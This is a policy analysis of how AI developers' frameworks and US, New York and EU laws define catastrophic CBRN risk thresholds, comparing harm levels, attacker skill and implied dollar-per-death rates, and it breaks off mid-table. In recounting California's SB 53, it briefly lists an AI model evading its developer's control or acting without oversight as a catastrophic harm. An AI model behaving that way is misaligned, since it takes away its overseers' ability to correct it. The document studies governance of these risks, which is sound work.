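Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set the threshold for novel weapons at those that could cause catastrophic harms "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". A note in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, refers to consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19".

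The changelog for version 3.4 attributes the new threshold to version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, and lists five other changes for version 3.4. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, prints the old and new wordings side by side, and the new wording already includes the COVID-19 comparison as it appeared in July.

The level of harm was only one of the things that moved:

| Element | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Versions 3.3 and 3.4 (May and July 2026) |
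|---|---|---|
| Harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to or worse than COVID-19 |
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Substitutes for scarce expertise, from design to use |
| Attacker | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Comparison | None given | The best AI models of 2023 |

"A small number of world-leading specialists" have the relevant expertise (hundreds of people, according to a note). A model now crosses the threshold if a team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of these specialists.

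In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic called this change a clarification of what it had always meant and argued that its earlier reasons for placing models below the threshold would still hold. Mowshowitz replied in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and that "revision", the word used in the policy itself, is the accurate term for the change.

Mowshowitz is right that it is a revision, but "strictly harder" overstates the change, because the harm test became easier to meet while the ability test became harder. A model that could replace a leading specialist in developing a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one. A model that only gave a team significant help with a far more harmful one would have crossed the old threshold but may not cross the new one.

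The ability test probably matters more in practice. When Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below the threshold in June, it conceded that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That is very close to the ability described in the February wording, so whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the February threshold depends on whether it could help with weapons far worse than COVID-19. The June statement leaves that open. There is no sign that Anthropic changed the wording to get this result, but outsiders can't rule out that the change decided it, and calling such a change a clarification makes that harder to see.

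### Rulings on newer models

None of Anthropic's rulings between February and November 2026 put a model over the threshold for novel weapons, though the company's confidence varied. In February it rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty". Claude Opus 4.6 was much closer to the threshold for known weapons, but Anthropic rated the risk from those weapons even lower because it had designed its filters for them and had not extended the filters to all the uses that novel weapons might involve.

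Anthropic was less sure about Claude Mythos 5 in June and still somewhat uncertain about Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. It also found that Claude Opus 5.5 does not reach the higher threshold, and in November, in its latest ruling, it found the same for Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November finding but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

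The wording matters partly because crossing the higher threshold would require the company to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to a wider range of uses. In February Anthropic warned that covering every relevant use could seriously slow beneficial research in the life sciences, and it wasn't sure that any way of bringing the risk very low would be worth that slowdown.

Anthropic currently gives different users access to different versions of a model. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A threshold therefore decides both whether a model is released and who gets which version.

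### OpenAI: a shorter list and a higher bar for experts

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, had a single CBRN category with four levels of risk: low, medium, high and critical. A model reached the high level if it let someone with basic training in a relevant field create a CBRN threat, or let an expert develop a novel one. It reached the critical level if it let an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, let anyone create a known one, or could complete the whole development cycle through connected equipment without a human.

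OpenAI's April 2025 version replaced the CBRN category with one for biological and chemical weapons, and kept only the High and Critical levels. The new High level covers models that give novices, defined as people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. The Critical level keeps the clause about experts and highly dangerous novel threats. It also keeps the clause about automation, but now limits it to biological threats.

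OpenAI also dropped the draft's high-risk provision for experts. Under the draft, a model that enabled an expert to develop a new, moderately dangerous chemical weapon would have been high risk even if it gave novices no useful help. The same model reaches neither level in the 2025 text, because it doesn't usefully help novices and the weapon isn't highly dangerous. Scale of harm now matters more in judging help to experts, since a weapon's novelty is no longer enough to meet a threshold.

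For biology, at least, OpenAI gives a benchmark for "highly dangerous" in its strictest level by comparing the threat with a new agent in the top category of the list kept by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). That category includes both smallpox, which spreads between people, and anthrax, which normally doesn't. The worst cases for agents in the category differ by several orders of magnitude, so the benchmark does not separate pandemic-class harm from a bounded attack.

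OpenAI moved radiological and nuclear weapons to its research categories, which cover areas that could lead to severe harm but don't yet meet its conditions for a full threshold. These categories have no High or Critical level. To be fully tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and net new, meaning that people could not cause it in the same way with existing tools. Its harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Nuclear weapons are clearly severe enough, so they must fail another condition, perhaps measurability, since much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

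OpenAI uses harm mainly to choose its categories. Within a category, the High level depends on weapon type and the user's skill, and its wording does not distinguish a weapon that could kill ten people from one that could kill ten million. Evaluators could fill that gap by applying the framework's general definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or injuries, to each threshold, but the framework leaves this to them. A model that reaches the High level must have safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level must also have them during development.

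### Meta: starting from the outcome

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, uses the opposite order. Meta first names catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. For each outcome, it works out threat scenarios, or ways someone could cause it, and then asks what a particular model would add to each scenario. This is close to the backward method that Koessler and colleagues recommend, although Meta does not start from a limit on expected harm.

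Meta assigns a model to one of three levels based on how much it would help someone carry out a threat scenario. A model is at the critical level if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out the scenario, and Meta would then stop development. It is at the high level if it gives significant uplift but isn't enough on its own. Meta would keep such a model inside the company and limit access to a small research group until it had reduced the risk. A model below that level is moderate, and Meta may release it.

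Meta defines its weapons outcomes in two tiers, which it still used in 2026 for its Code World Model. The first covers known, medium-impact chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill. The second covers high-impact biological weapons in the hands of experts. Neither includes radiological or nuclear weapons.

No other developer combines the two groupings so openly. The tiers also reflect a sensible view of where a model makes a difference. Skilled people can already produce lesser weapons, so a model adds little there, and a beginner would need a great deal of help to produce the most dangerous pathogens. But a model that could give a beginner that much help would be more dangerous than anything on the list. Meta's two outcomes cover this case only by implication, since such a model would presumably help experts too.

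The terms "medium-impact" and "high-impact" do not specify the boundary between the tiers, so two evaluators could place the same toxin in different ones. "Uniquely" is also a hard condition to meet. If two companies had equally capable models, each could argue that neither model uniquely enabled anything.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, covered only biological weapons. It set one level for models that could help amateurs develop known threats and another for models that could help experts develop novel ones. In February 2025 the company widened the category to all CBRN weapons and added a test of harm. A model met the test if it could substantially increase the ability of someone with few resources to cause a mass-casualty event. In September 2025 the company changed the test to whether a model's help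 to people with low to medium resources would result in additional expected harm at severe scale.

Expected harm is the right quantity in principle because it combines N, P and h. It is also the hardest to obtain from a test, for the reasons that led Anterola and colleagues to give no figures for biology. A model that helps only a little with nuclear weapons would not cross Google DeepMind's threshold merely because they are on its list, so the list's breadth is less of a problem than it would be for a company with a threshold based on ability alone.

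Microsoft's framework of February 2025 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It grades models from low to critical by how much they help someone develop and use such a weapon. A model that helps with a dirty bomb can therefore receive the same grade as one that helps equally with a contagious pathogen.

In August 2025 xAI instead set a limit on the share of restricted requests about chemical and biological weapons that a model answers, which must stay below one in 20. This measures the model's safeguards rather than its underlying ability. Outsiders with the same set of requests could check the result, but it counts every answer equally, whether the request concerns a minor poison or a pandemic virus. The limit is also loose for a persistent user. If each attempt independently had a 5 percent chance of getting an answer, a user would have a 64 percent chance of getting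 at least one answer in 20 tries.

### The thresholds side by side

The table shows what each threshold specifies about the weapon, the harm, the person and whether the weapon is new. It leaves out Microsoft, which grades how much a model helps, and xAI, which measures how often a model answers.

| Threshold | Weapon type | Harm | Attacker's skill or resources | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2025, lower | CBRN | None stated | Basic technical background | Any |
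| Anthropic 3.4, lower | Chemical, biological | Serious potential for catastrophe | Basic technical background | Known |
| Anthropic 3.4, higher | Chemical, biological | COVID-19 or worse | Well-resourced team lacking a top specialist | Novel |
| OpenAI 2023, high | CBRN | None stated | Basic training, or expert | Any for basic training, novel for experts |
| OpenAI 2025, High | Chemical, biological | None in the threshold itself | Basic technical background | Known |
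| OpenAI 2025, Critical | Chemical, biological | Highly dangerous, if an expert develops it | Expert, or no person needed | Novel, or a regulated agent if automated |
| Meta 2025, medium tier | Chemical, biological | Medium impact | Low or moderate skill | Known |
| Meta 2025, high tier | Biological | High impact | High skill | Not the deciding factor |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN | Severe expected harm | Low to medium resources | Not specified |

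Every row in the table names a weapon type. Most of the later rows also mention harm, nearly always with an adjective. Only Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 refers to an event with an estimated death toll.

The table also shows that Anthropic's and OpenAI's current wording both pair beginners with known weapons and experts with novel ones. This pairing is a reasonable description of what each group might attempt, but it is less useful for sorting by severity, because a new weapon is not necessarily worse than a known one. The virus behind the 1918 influenza is known and killed tens of millions of people, while a newly designed toxin might harm only those who touch it. In Anthropic's policy, help with the 1918 virus falls under the lower threshold, as does help with known chemical weapons. Help with the new toxin could reach the higher threshold only if the toxin's effects could rival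 a pandemic's.

Both companies' lower thresholds therefore have a lesser form of the old CBRN category's defect. They no longer group dirty bombs with pandemics, but they still group chemical attacks with pandemics, and the difference between those two accounts for most of the spread in harm. Anthropic corrects for this through its internal priorities, and Meta does so through its wording.

### One model under three policies

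Suppose a company's model has three abilities. It gives people with basic technical training significant help with a known chemical weapon that could kill a few hundred people. It gives the same people some help with a radiological device that would kill few people but close a business district for months. It also speeds up an expert team's work on a new pathogen about as harmful as COVID-19, although the team would still have to recruit a leading specialist.

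| Ability | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, 2025 | Meta, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical weapon, basic training | Unclear: type and skill fit, harm may not | High level reached | Medium tier: high risk |
| Radiological device, basic training | No threshold | No threshold, research category only | No outcome listed |
| New pathogen, expert team | Not crossed: the specialist is still needed | Probably below Critical | High tier: high risk |
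| Likely result | Depends on the reading of "catastrophic" | Release with safeguards | No release until Meta reduces the risk |

The policies treat the chemical weapon differently because Anthropic attaches a very severe description of harm to its lower threshold and OpenAI attaches none. In practice the difference would be smaller than the table suggests, because Anthropic already protects its most capable models as if they had crossed the lower threshold. But a company that followed the text of Anthropic's policy with less caution could release the model without special safeguards.

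The thresholds also give different results for the pathogen, but for another reason. OpenAI's and Anthropic's require that the model make something possible, while Meta's high level requires only significant uplift. A model that speeds up a team's work, but leaves the team unable to finish without a specialist, meets Meta's threshold but not OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

Under Anthropic's February wording, the model would also have stayed below the threshold, but for the opposite reason. It significantly helps the team, but the pathogen's harm is not far beyond that of COVID-19. If the pathogen were many times worse than COVID-19, the model would cross the February threshold but not the July one.

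None of the three policies has a threshold that the radiological ability could reach. Google DeepMind and Microsoft would at least have to consider it, since both list radiological weapons. Google DeepMind's decision would depend on whether a closed business district counts as severe harm. A policy with a tier for mass disruption would cover the ability even if it didn't mention radiation.

### Is a shortage of materials a reason to drop two weapon types?

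The best reason any developer has given for leaving radiological and nuclear weapons out of its thresholds is Anthropic's argument that the materials are hard to get. If almost nobody can get the material for a nuclear weapon, even a model that explains every other step perfectly adds little risk. Anthropic can then spend its limited testing effort on the weapons where its models could add the most risk.

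But even when a scarce material keeps the added chance of success small, the added harm may not be small. Suppose a model raises a would-be attacker's chance of having the necessary knowledge from 10 to 50 percent, for both a chemical and a nuclear weapon. Half of would-be attackers can get the materials for the chemical weapon, and one in 10,000 can get them for the nuclear one. A successful chemical attack kills 20 people, and a nuclear one kills 100,000. On average, the model then adds four deaths per would-be attacker for either weapon.

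- For the chemical weapon, the chance of success rises from 5 to 25 percent. The model adds 0.20 × 20 = 4 expected deaths per attempt.
- For the nuclear weapon, the chance rises from 0.001 to 0.005 percent. The model adds 0.00004 × 100,000 = 4 expected deaths per attempt.

The barrier is 5,000 times as strict and the harm 5,000 times as great, so the two cancel out. But far fewer people would attempt the nuclear weapon, which lowers its total expected harm, and the true barrier may be much stricter than one in 10,000. The argument may well be right about the outcome, but pointing to materials alone can't settle it, because it needs an estimate of how scarce they are relative to the harm.

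A stronger version of the argument rests on who can get the materials. For nuclear weapons these are mostly states, and a state with a nuclear programme employs its own experts, so a model does not help it much. Nor does a model much help a terrorist cell that has no materials. The argument is weakest for a state of moderate means that has some material but too few experts. Anthropic's threshold of March 2025 was about moderately resourced state programmes, and it covered all four weapon types. When the company replaced it, the policy lost its only provision for the case in which nuclear knowledge might be the obstacle.

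The footnote gives one explanation for both nuclear and radiological weapons, but radiological weapons need their own. Their material is far less scarce than a nuclear weapon's, since hospitals and industry use radioactive sources, and the Goiânia accident happened because one had been left behind. A better reason than scarcity to expect little uplift is that a crude radiological device takes much less expertise to make than a virus or a nuclear bomb. The device would also probably kill few people, so a policy concerned only with deaths can leave radiological weapons out, but a policy that counts economic loss can't do so on these grounds, because an attack could cause tens of billions of dollars in losses even if the model's contribution were modest.

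There are also practical reasons to keep all four types. Question sets take few resources to run. Barriers can also change. The argument depends on the assumption that a model can't affect access to materials, which is safer for a model that answers questions than for one that works on its own for days. And because so much nuclear knowledge is secret, a company can't safely conclude from its own tests that its model has no dangerous nuclear knowledge, which may be why Anthropic still works with the US Department of Energy.

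Adding weapon types to a policy can make it worse if they all share one label. A single CBRN threshold blurs findings about different weapon types, as the WMD label did over Iraq, and encourages filters that hinder people who work in nuclear medicine or power generation. Neither objection applies to a separate nuclear entry with its own test.

The materials argument therefore justifies spending less on radiological and nuclear testing, but it is a much weaker reason for having no threshold at all, particularly for nuclear weapons, where an error would do the most harm. OpenAI's research category is a reasonable compromise, but it sets no level that requires action. Under a firmer arrangement, a company would reserve expensive trials for biology and keep a nuclear threshold that depends on government testers, who can see the secret material and could tell the company when a model gives real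 help to a state programme that lacks experts.

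## How laws and standards define catastrophic AI risk

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons about three months after adopting it. Legislators can't revise a statute that easily, so their definitions have to work for models nobody has built yet. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American law on the safety of the most capable models. New York has since adopted SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and a federal bill uses it with only a few words changed.

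### California's definition, clause by clause

AGORA's copy of the enacted text defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to a large amount of harm, in a single incident, through one of three kinds of conduct.

The law gives developers exact figures for the size of the harm, but no probability. It sets the required likelihood only with the phrase "foreseeable and material", and the legislature defined neither word.

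"Materially contribute" is the law's version of uplift. The law excludes information that people can find "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's foundation model gives the same answers, which prevents one form of the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about. The exclusion covers only information, so a model could still materially contribute by correcting a user's mistakes over several weeks, which no website does, even if every fact involved is online.

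To count as catastrophic under California's SB 53, a harm must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". Property can be intangible, but a fall in share value doesn't count, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis for legislators.

The first kind of conduct is expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The second is an act by the model, without meaningful human oversight, that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it. The third is the model evading the control of its developer or user. Weapon type matters only to the first, so a model that murdered 51 people while acting alone would fall under the second whatever weapon it used.

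The definition changed considerably in the bill's last months. The July 2025 draft, which the same committee also analysed, set the minimum at more than 100 casualties. Halving that number widened the law, but other changes narrowed it. The draft counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so a group's series of small chemical attacks could have reached the minimum together. The enacted text requires one incident to reach it alone, which excludes such a series, the form Anthropic thinks a chemical catastrophe would probably take. The draft also covered a model that merely assisted in a cyberattack, whereas the enacted text requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight.

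### Both the harm and the conduct are necessary

Summaries of the law often lose this structure. Help with a CBRN weapon is a catastrophic risk only if it also creates a foreseeable and material risk of harm above one of the law's two figures. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's note, gives the figures correctly but introduces the conduct with "This includes scenarios such as", which presents a closed list as a set of examples. A reader could easily conclude that any help with a CBRN weapon qualifies, however little harm would follow.

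The committee's September synopsis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It mistakenly leaves out serious injuries and the conduct involved.

The table applies the joint test to six events, assuming each time that a frontier model gave someone significant help.

| Event | Listed conduct? | Enough harm? | Meets the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
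| Dirty bomb that kills five people and closes a business district | Only if the help was expert-level | Depends on how much of the loss is property damage | Uncertain |
| Chemical attack that kills 10 and seriously injures 30 | Yes, if the help was expert-level | No | No |
| Chemical attack that kills 20 and seriously injures 40 | Yes, if the help was expert-level | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic from a deliberate release | Yes, if the help was expert-level | Yes | Yes |
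| Pandemic from an accident in legitimate research | Probably not, because there is no weapon | Yes | Probably not |
| Truck bomb that kills 500 people | No | Yes | No |

The dirty bomb is the hardest case, even though the law names radiological weapons. Contaminated buildings are damaged property, and an owner who can't enter a building for a year has arguably lost something. But lost sales and halted trade, which made up most of the loss in the modelled port attack, are harder to count as property damage or loss. The July draft referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which might have covered more. A crude device also takes less expertise than most CBRN weapons, so a model's help might not be expert-level.

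The table doesn't fully settle the case of the small chemical attack, because it uses the final toll, while the definition is about risk, which a developer has to judge before anyone knows the toll. The median chemical attack by a non-state group has killed nobody, but the worst killed 200 people. Whether help with such a weapon counts therefore depends on whether a small chance of an unusually bad attack is "material", and a cautious developer would assume that it is.

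A deliberate pandemic would kill so many more people than the minimum that nobody needs to estimate the death toll. The infections would spread over months, but they would all arise from one release, so they count as a "single incident" on the natural reading of that phrase. A laboratory accident is different because the conduct must involve a "weapon". The statute doesn't define that word, but researchers who study a virus to make a vaccine are not making a weapon.

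The truck bomb falls outside the definition no matter how many people it kills, because a person used it and explosives are not on the list. US criminal law, by contrast, counts even a pipe bomb as a weapon of mass destruction.

The definition determines which risks a large developer's published framework must address and which risks the developer must not make false statements about. Meeting it doesn't make a model illegal. The whistleblower provisions, which FindLaw (2026) reproduces, repeat the test but apply it to any foundation model that a frontier developer makes, including smaller ones. The legislature found that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and the law permits but doesn't require thresholds with several tiers. The definition itself has a single level, so an attack that seriously injures 51 people and a pandemic that kills 50 million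 both count as catastrophic.

### New York's amended law

The original bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, published by the New York State Senate, used a different test that combined the scale of harm with its cause. It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm had to result from a CBRN weapon, or from a model acting with limited human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill did not require a model's help with a weapon to be expert-level.

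Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The definitions in New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) take effect on 1 January 2027 and use California's wording for catastrophic risk, including the three kinds of conduct and the exclusions. Whether a risk from CBRN misuse is covered therefore depends on both the weapon type and the harm.

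The amendments also reduced how much depends on the definition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original law prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A company or a court would therefore have had to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. The amended law drops this prohibition, so the definition mainly determines what companies must assess and publish. However, New York gave its regulator broad rulemaking power, which California's agency lacks. The regulator may be able to settle some questions the shared wording leaves open, such as what counts as a weapon.

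Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, written before the governor signed the Illinois bill, groups it with the California and New York laws as part of one emerging framework.

### The EU's list of risks

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI instead requires companies that sign its safety chapter to always assess four risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as CBRN threats, loss of control, offensive cyber abilities and harmful manipulation. A company must assess CBRN threats because of the type of weapon involved, even if it hasn't predicted that an attack would kill 50 people, or any other number.

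Harm becomes relevant at the next step, when the company gauges how likely and how severe each risk is, decides whether it is acceptable, and adds safeguards until it is. The company therefore assesses both a dirty bomb and a pandemic, but it need not apply the same safeguards to both. The code's CBRN entry covers accidents as well as attacks, so it includes the laboratory accident that California's definition probably misses.

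Signatories must also look for other broad types of risk, which include risks to public health, public security and fundamental rights, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises the factors they use to decide whether such a risk is "systemic". These include how large the social or economic impact would be, whether the harm could arrive faster than anyone can respond, and whether people could reverse it. Most of these factors concern the harm rather than the technology, so a new kind of weapon could come under the code without anyone adding it to the list.

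The weakness of this approach is that its factors are not quantified. Two companies could reasonably disagree about whether a truck bomb is a systemic risk, and each decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) partly compensates by placing the burden of uncertainty on signatories, which often have to use at least state-of-the-art measures unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk.

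### Federal drafts in the United States

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The most detailed text available is the July 2026 version of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), under Representative Jay Obernolte's name. It has the same harm figures, single-incident requirement and three kinds of conduct as California's law, but two changes make its weapons clause broader.

The federal draft changes California's definition in two ways. It adds cyber weapons to the four CBRN types, so a model that helps a person develop a cyber weapon can meet the definition even if it never acts alone. It also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". California requires the help to be expert-level and also excludes public information, whereas simple advice would be enough under the federal draft if it was not publicly available. Help with a dirty bomb would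 therefore qualify more easily, although the doubt about lost trade would remain.

The draft also considers the size of the harm in a second test. Independent organisations would judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. A pandemic and an attack with 51 casualties would both meet the definition, but a model could fail the second test at a far lower probability of causing the pandemic than of causing the attack. Neither California's definition nor New York's distinguishes between the two events.

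The definition would matter more under the federal proposal than under state law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, so the Secretary might have to defend a forecast of harm under cross-examination. Officials could not use this power if they expected an imminent chemical attack to injure 30 people and damage little property.

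The FRONTIER Act has been revised since July. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December that the revised version was one of three serious bills before Congress, alongside the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The July version would have overridden laws such as SB 53, but none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws, so California's definition would probably still matter if one of them passed.

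| Text | Role of weapon type | Role of harm | What decides coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Expert-level CBRN help is one of three listed kinds of conduct | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Both together |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | As in California | Both together |
| EU code of practice | Companies must always assess CBRN risks | Severity affects whether a risk is acceptable and brings in unlisted risks | Type for CBRN, mainly harm for unlisted risks |
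| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | CBRN and cyber weapons, if the help is not public | California's figures, then magnitude weighed against benefits | Both together |

### Advice to separate the four types

All of these texts keep CBRN as one item. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI, with "CBRN Information" as one of 12 categories. In June 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* advised against this grouping and recommended changing the category to "CBRN Capabilities", separating the four types, or both.

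The centre thought "information" was too broad because it would include general facts about anthrax, which occurs in nature. It also thought the term was too narrow, because an AI system that ran an automated laboratory could be dangerous without giving anyone information. The centre proposed a definition based on abilities that could enable "high-consequence (ie, societal-level) harms" by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear means. Like California's test, this definition combines weapon type with scale of harm, but it sets no figure for the scale.

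The centre separated the types mainly because they call for different safeguards. Specialised AI tools for designing biological molecules were advancing quickly, while comparable tools for radiological and nuclear weapons were not, so a company would need to act on different things at different stages of development. The balance of risks and benefits would also differ. Since companies can't assess everything, the centre wanted them to start with unacceptable risks. It named two in biology: AI that makes it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that could start a pandemic, and AI that makes it much easier to create new ones.

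The centre therefore used weapon type to decide which safeguards might work and scale of harm to decide what to assess first. Its case is strongest for treating biological risks separately. The centre noted in a footnote that its expertise was in biological risks and that it was not commenting on the threat from the other three types, so its response gives little reason to separate, for example, radiological from nuclear weapons.

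NIST accepted about half of this advice. In the final guide, published in July 2024, it renamed the category "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and added design capabilities to the description, but it kept the four types together. The centre had written "and/or", so NIST could say it had done what was asked. Companies that follow the guide still have one heading for risks that the centre thought needed different treatment.

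The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, first sorts risks by how they arise, separating malicious use from malfunctions and wider effects on society. Under malicious use, biological and chemical weapons share one section, while radiological and nuclear weapons have no section of their own. This narrower grouping is closer to the current thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI than to any of the laws, and it puts a contained chemical attack under the same heading as a pandemic.

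### Lists and harm figures as legal tests

The main legal advantage of a list is that people can apply it before any harm occurs. A developer, an outside auditor or a judge can tell whether a model is answering questions about nerve agents without estimating how many people an attack would kill. Companies also know in advance what they have to test. California's legislature valued this kind of certainty when it defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a number developers can plan for. Officials who review that definition must aim to let developers know as early as possible, ideally before training begins, whether the law covers them. The CBRN list comes close to giving developers this early certainty, unlike a casualty forecast.

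A list of weapon types goes out of date. The FRONTIER Act added cyber weapons only ten months after California enacted SB 53. California's annual review may not catch such omissions, because it covers the definitions of models and developers but not of catastrophic risk. The UN's 1948 definition had a clause for future weapons, but none of the American texts has an equivalent for weapons that people use with a model's help.

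A threshold based on the amount of harm can apply to any technology, so legislators don't have to guess which weapon will matter in ten years, and nobody has to argue about whether a toxin is chemical or biological. But the unit of harm affects which weapons the threshold covers. A threshold for property damage covers weapons that destroy buildings more readily than weapons that harm people but leave buildings standing.

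The usual objection to a harm threshold is that it requires forecasting events that have rarely or never happened. How much this matters depends on the threshold. Researchers disagree about whether an average pandemic would kill one million people or ten million, but every plausible estimate is far above California's threshold of 50, so pandemics are covered either way. With a threshold that low, the toll is difficult to forecast mainly for chemical and radiological attacks, which could kill more or fewer people than that. For a pandemic, the difficult question is how likely the attack is, and a list of weapon types would not answer that either. But a threshold low enough to avoid most arguments about the size of the harm is too low to separate a serious attack from a global disaster.

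Regulators could also forecast the scale of harm once and translate it into something companies can measure. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that US agencies set common hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. It is modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The nuclear categories reflect how far an accident's consequences could reach, but a facility's initial category depends mainly on how much radioactive material it holds, which the operator can measure. AI has no equivalent quantity yet, because test scores don't measure harm.

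A casualty threshold is easier to apply after an attack than before one, because officials can count the casualties. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and by then nobody has to forecast whether casualties will pass the threshold of 50. But the threshold excludes the cases from which regulators could learn most. If a model gave expert-level help with a chemical attack that injured 30 people, or with a biological attack that failed, the developer would probably have no duty to report it under that clause. Such cases are the best available evidence about P, the chance that an attempt succeeds. A list of weapon types with no minimum harm would work better for incident reports.

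A test that requires both a listed weapon and a minimum scale of harm excludes any risk that fails either requirement. The American definitions exclude a truck bomb because it isn't on the list, and a small chemical attack because it does too little harm. The EU code can cover a risk through either its list or its harm factors. Which structure is better depends on what happens once a risk is covered. Suspending a model by mistake has serious consequences, so it makes sense to require both a listed weapon and a large expected harm, as the FRONTIER Act does. Asking a company to assess a risk and publish a summary is much less burdensome, which makes a broad test easier to justify. California and New York combine the narrow test with the lighter duties.

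## Putting deaths and money on one scale

SB 53's definition sets a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, which implies an exchange rate of $20 million per casualty. Several company policies also join a casualty figure and a money figure with "or". This lets one definition cover both a chemical attack, which mainly hurts people, and a dirty bomb, which mainly closes buildings, but the implied rates differ widely between definitions.

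### Implied rates from $1 million to $100 million

The July 2025 draft of SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, implied a value of $10 million per casualty. The legislature later halved the casualty figure but kept the dollar figure, which doubled the implied value to $20 million.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as "thousands" of casualties or "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage, without giving exact figures. If these mean 2,000 casualties and $200 billion, treating them as equivalent implies $100 million per casualty. That falls to $40 million with 5,000 casualties and $200 billion, and rises to $250 million with 2,000 casualties and $500 billion. OpenAI writes that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. These thresholds may change, since Constantin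 (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

OpenAI has a second definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties in California and Europe. It covers risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident, which works out to $20 million per death. OpenAI says its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and the older one's thresholds are at least 40 times as high for casualties and 200 times as high for money. The newer one mentions only fatalities, although the California law it implements also counts serious injuries. Because the figures follow the word "including", OpenAI can still consider an attack that seriously injures 60 people and kills none, but an employee who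 applied the figures literally would leave it out.

Elon Musk's company xAI has changed its definition twice in a year. In August 2025, xAI (2025) focused on requests that posed a real risk of more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, which implies a rate of $10 million per death. In December, xAI (2025) adopted SB 53's definition word for word, including its implied rate of $20 million. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June has no figure for deaths or money. The company now says only that it considers the "scale and probability of harm" when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This avoids implying an exchange rate, but it also leaves outsiders without a figure to check the company's decisions against.

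The oldest of these pairs comes from philosophy. In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković wrote that an event causing 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses would count as a global catastrophe, while one causing 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not. They deliberately left the cases in between vague. At both levels, the figures equate one death with $1 million in losses.

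| Definition | Casualties | Money | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
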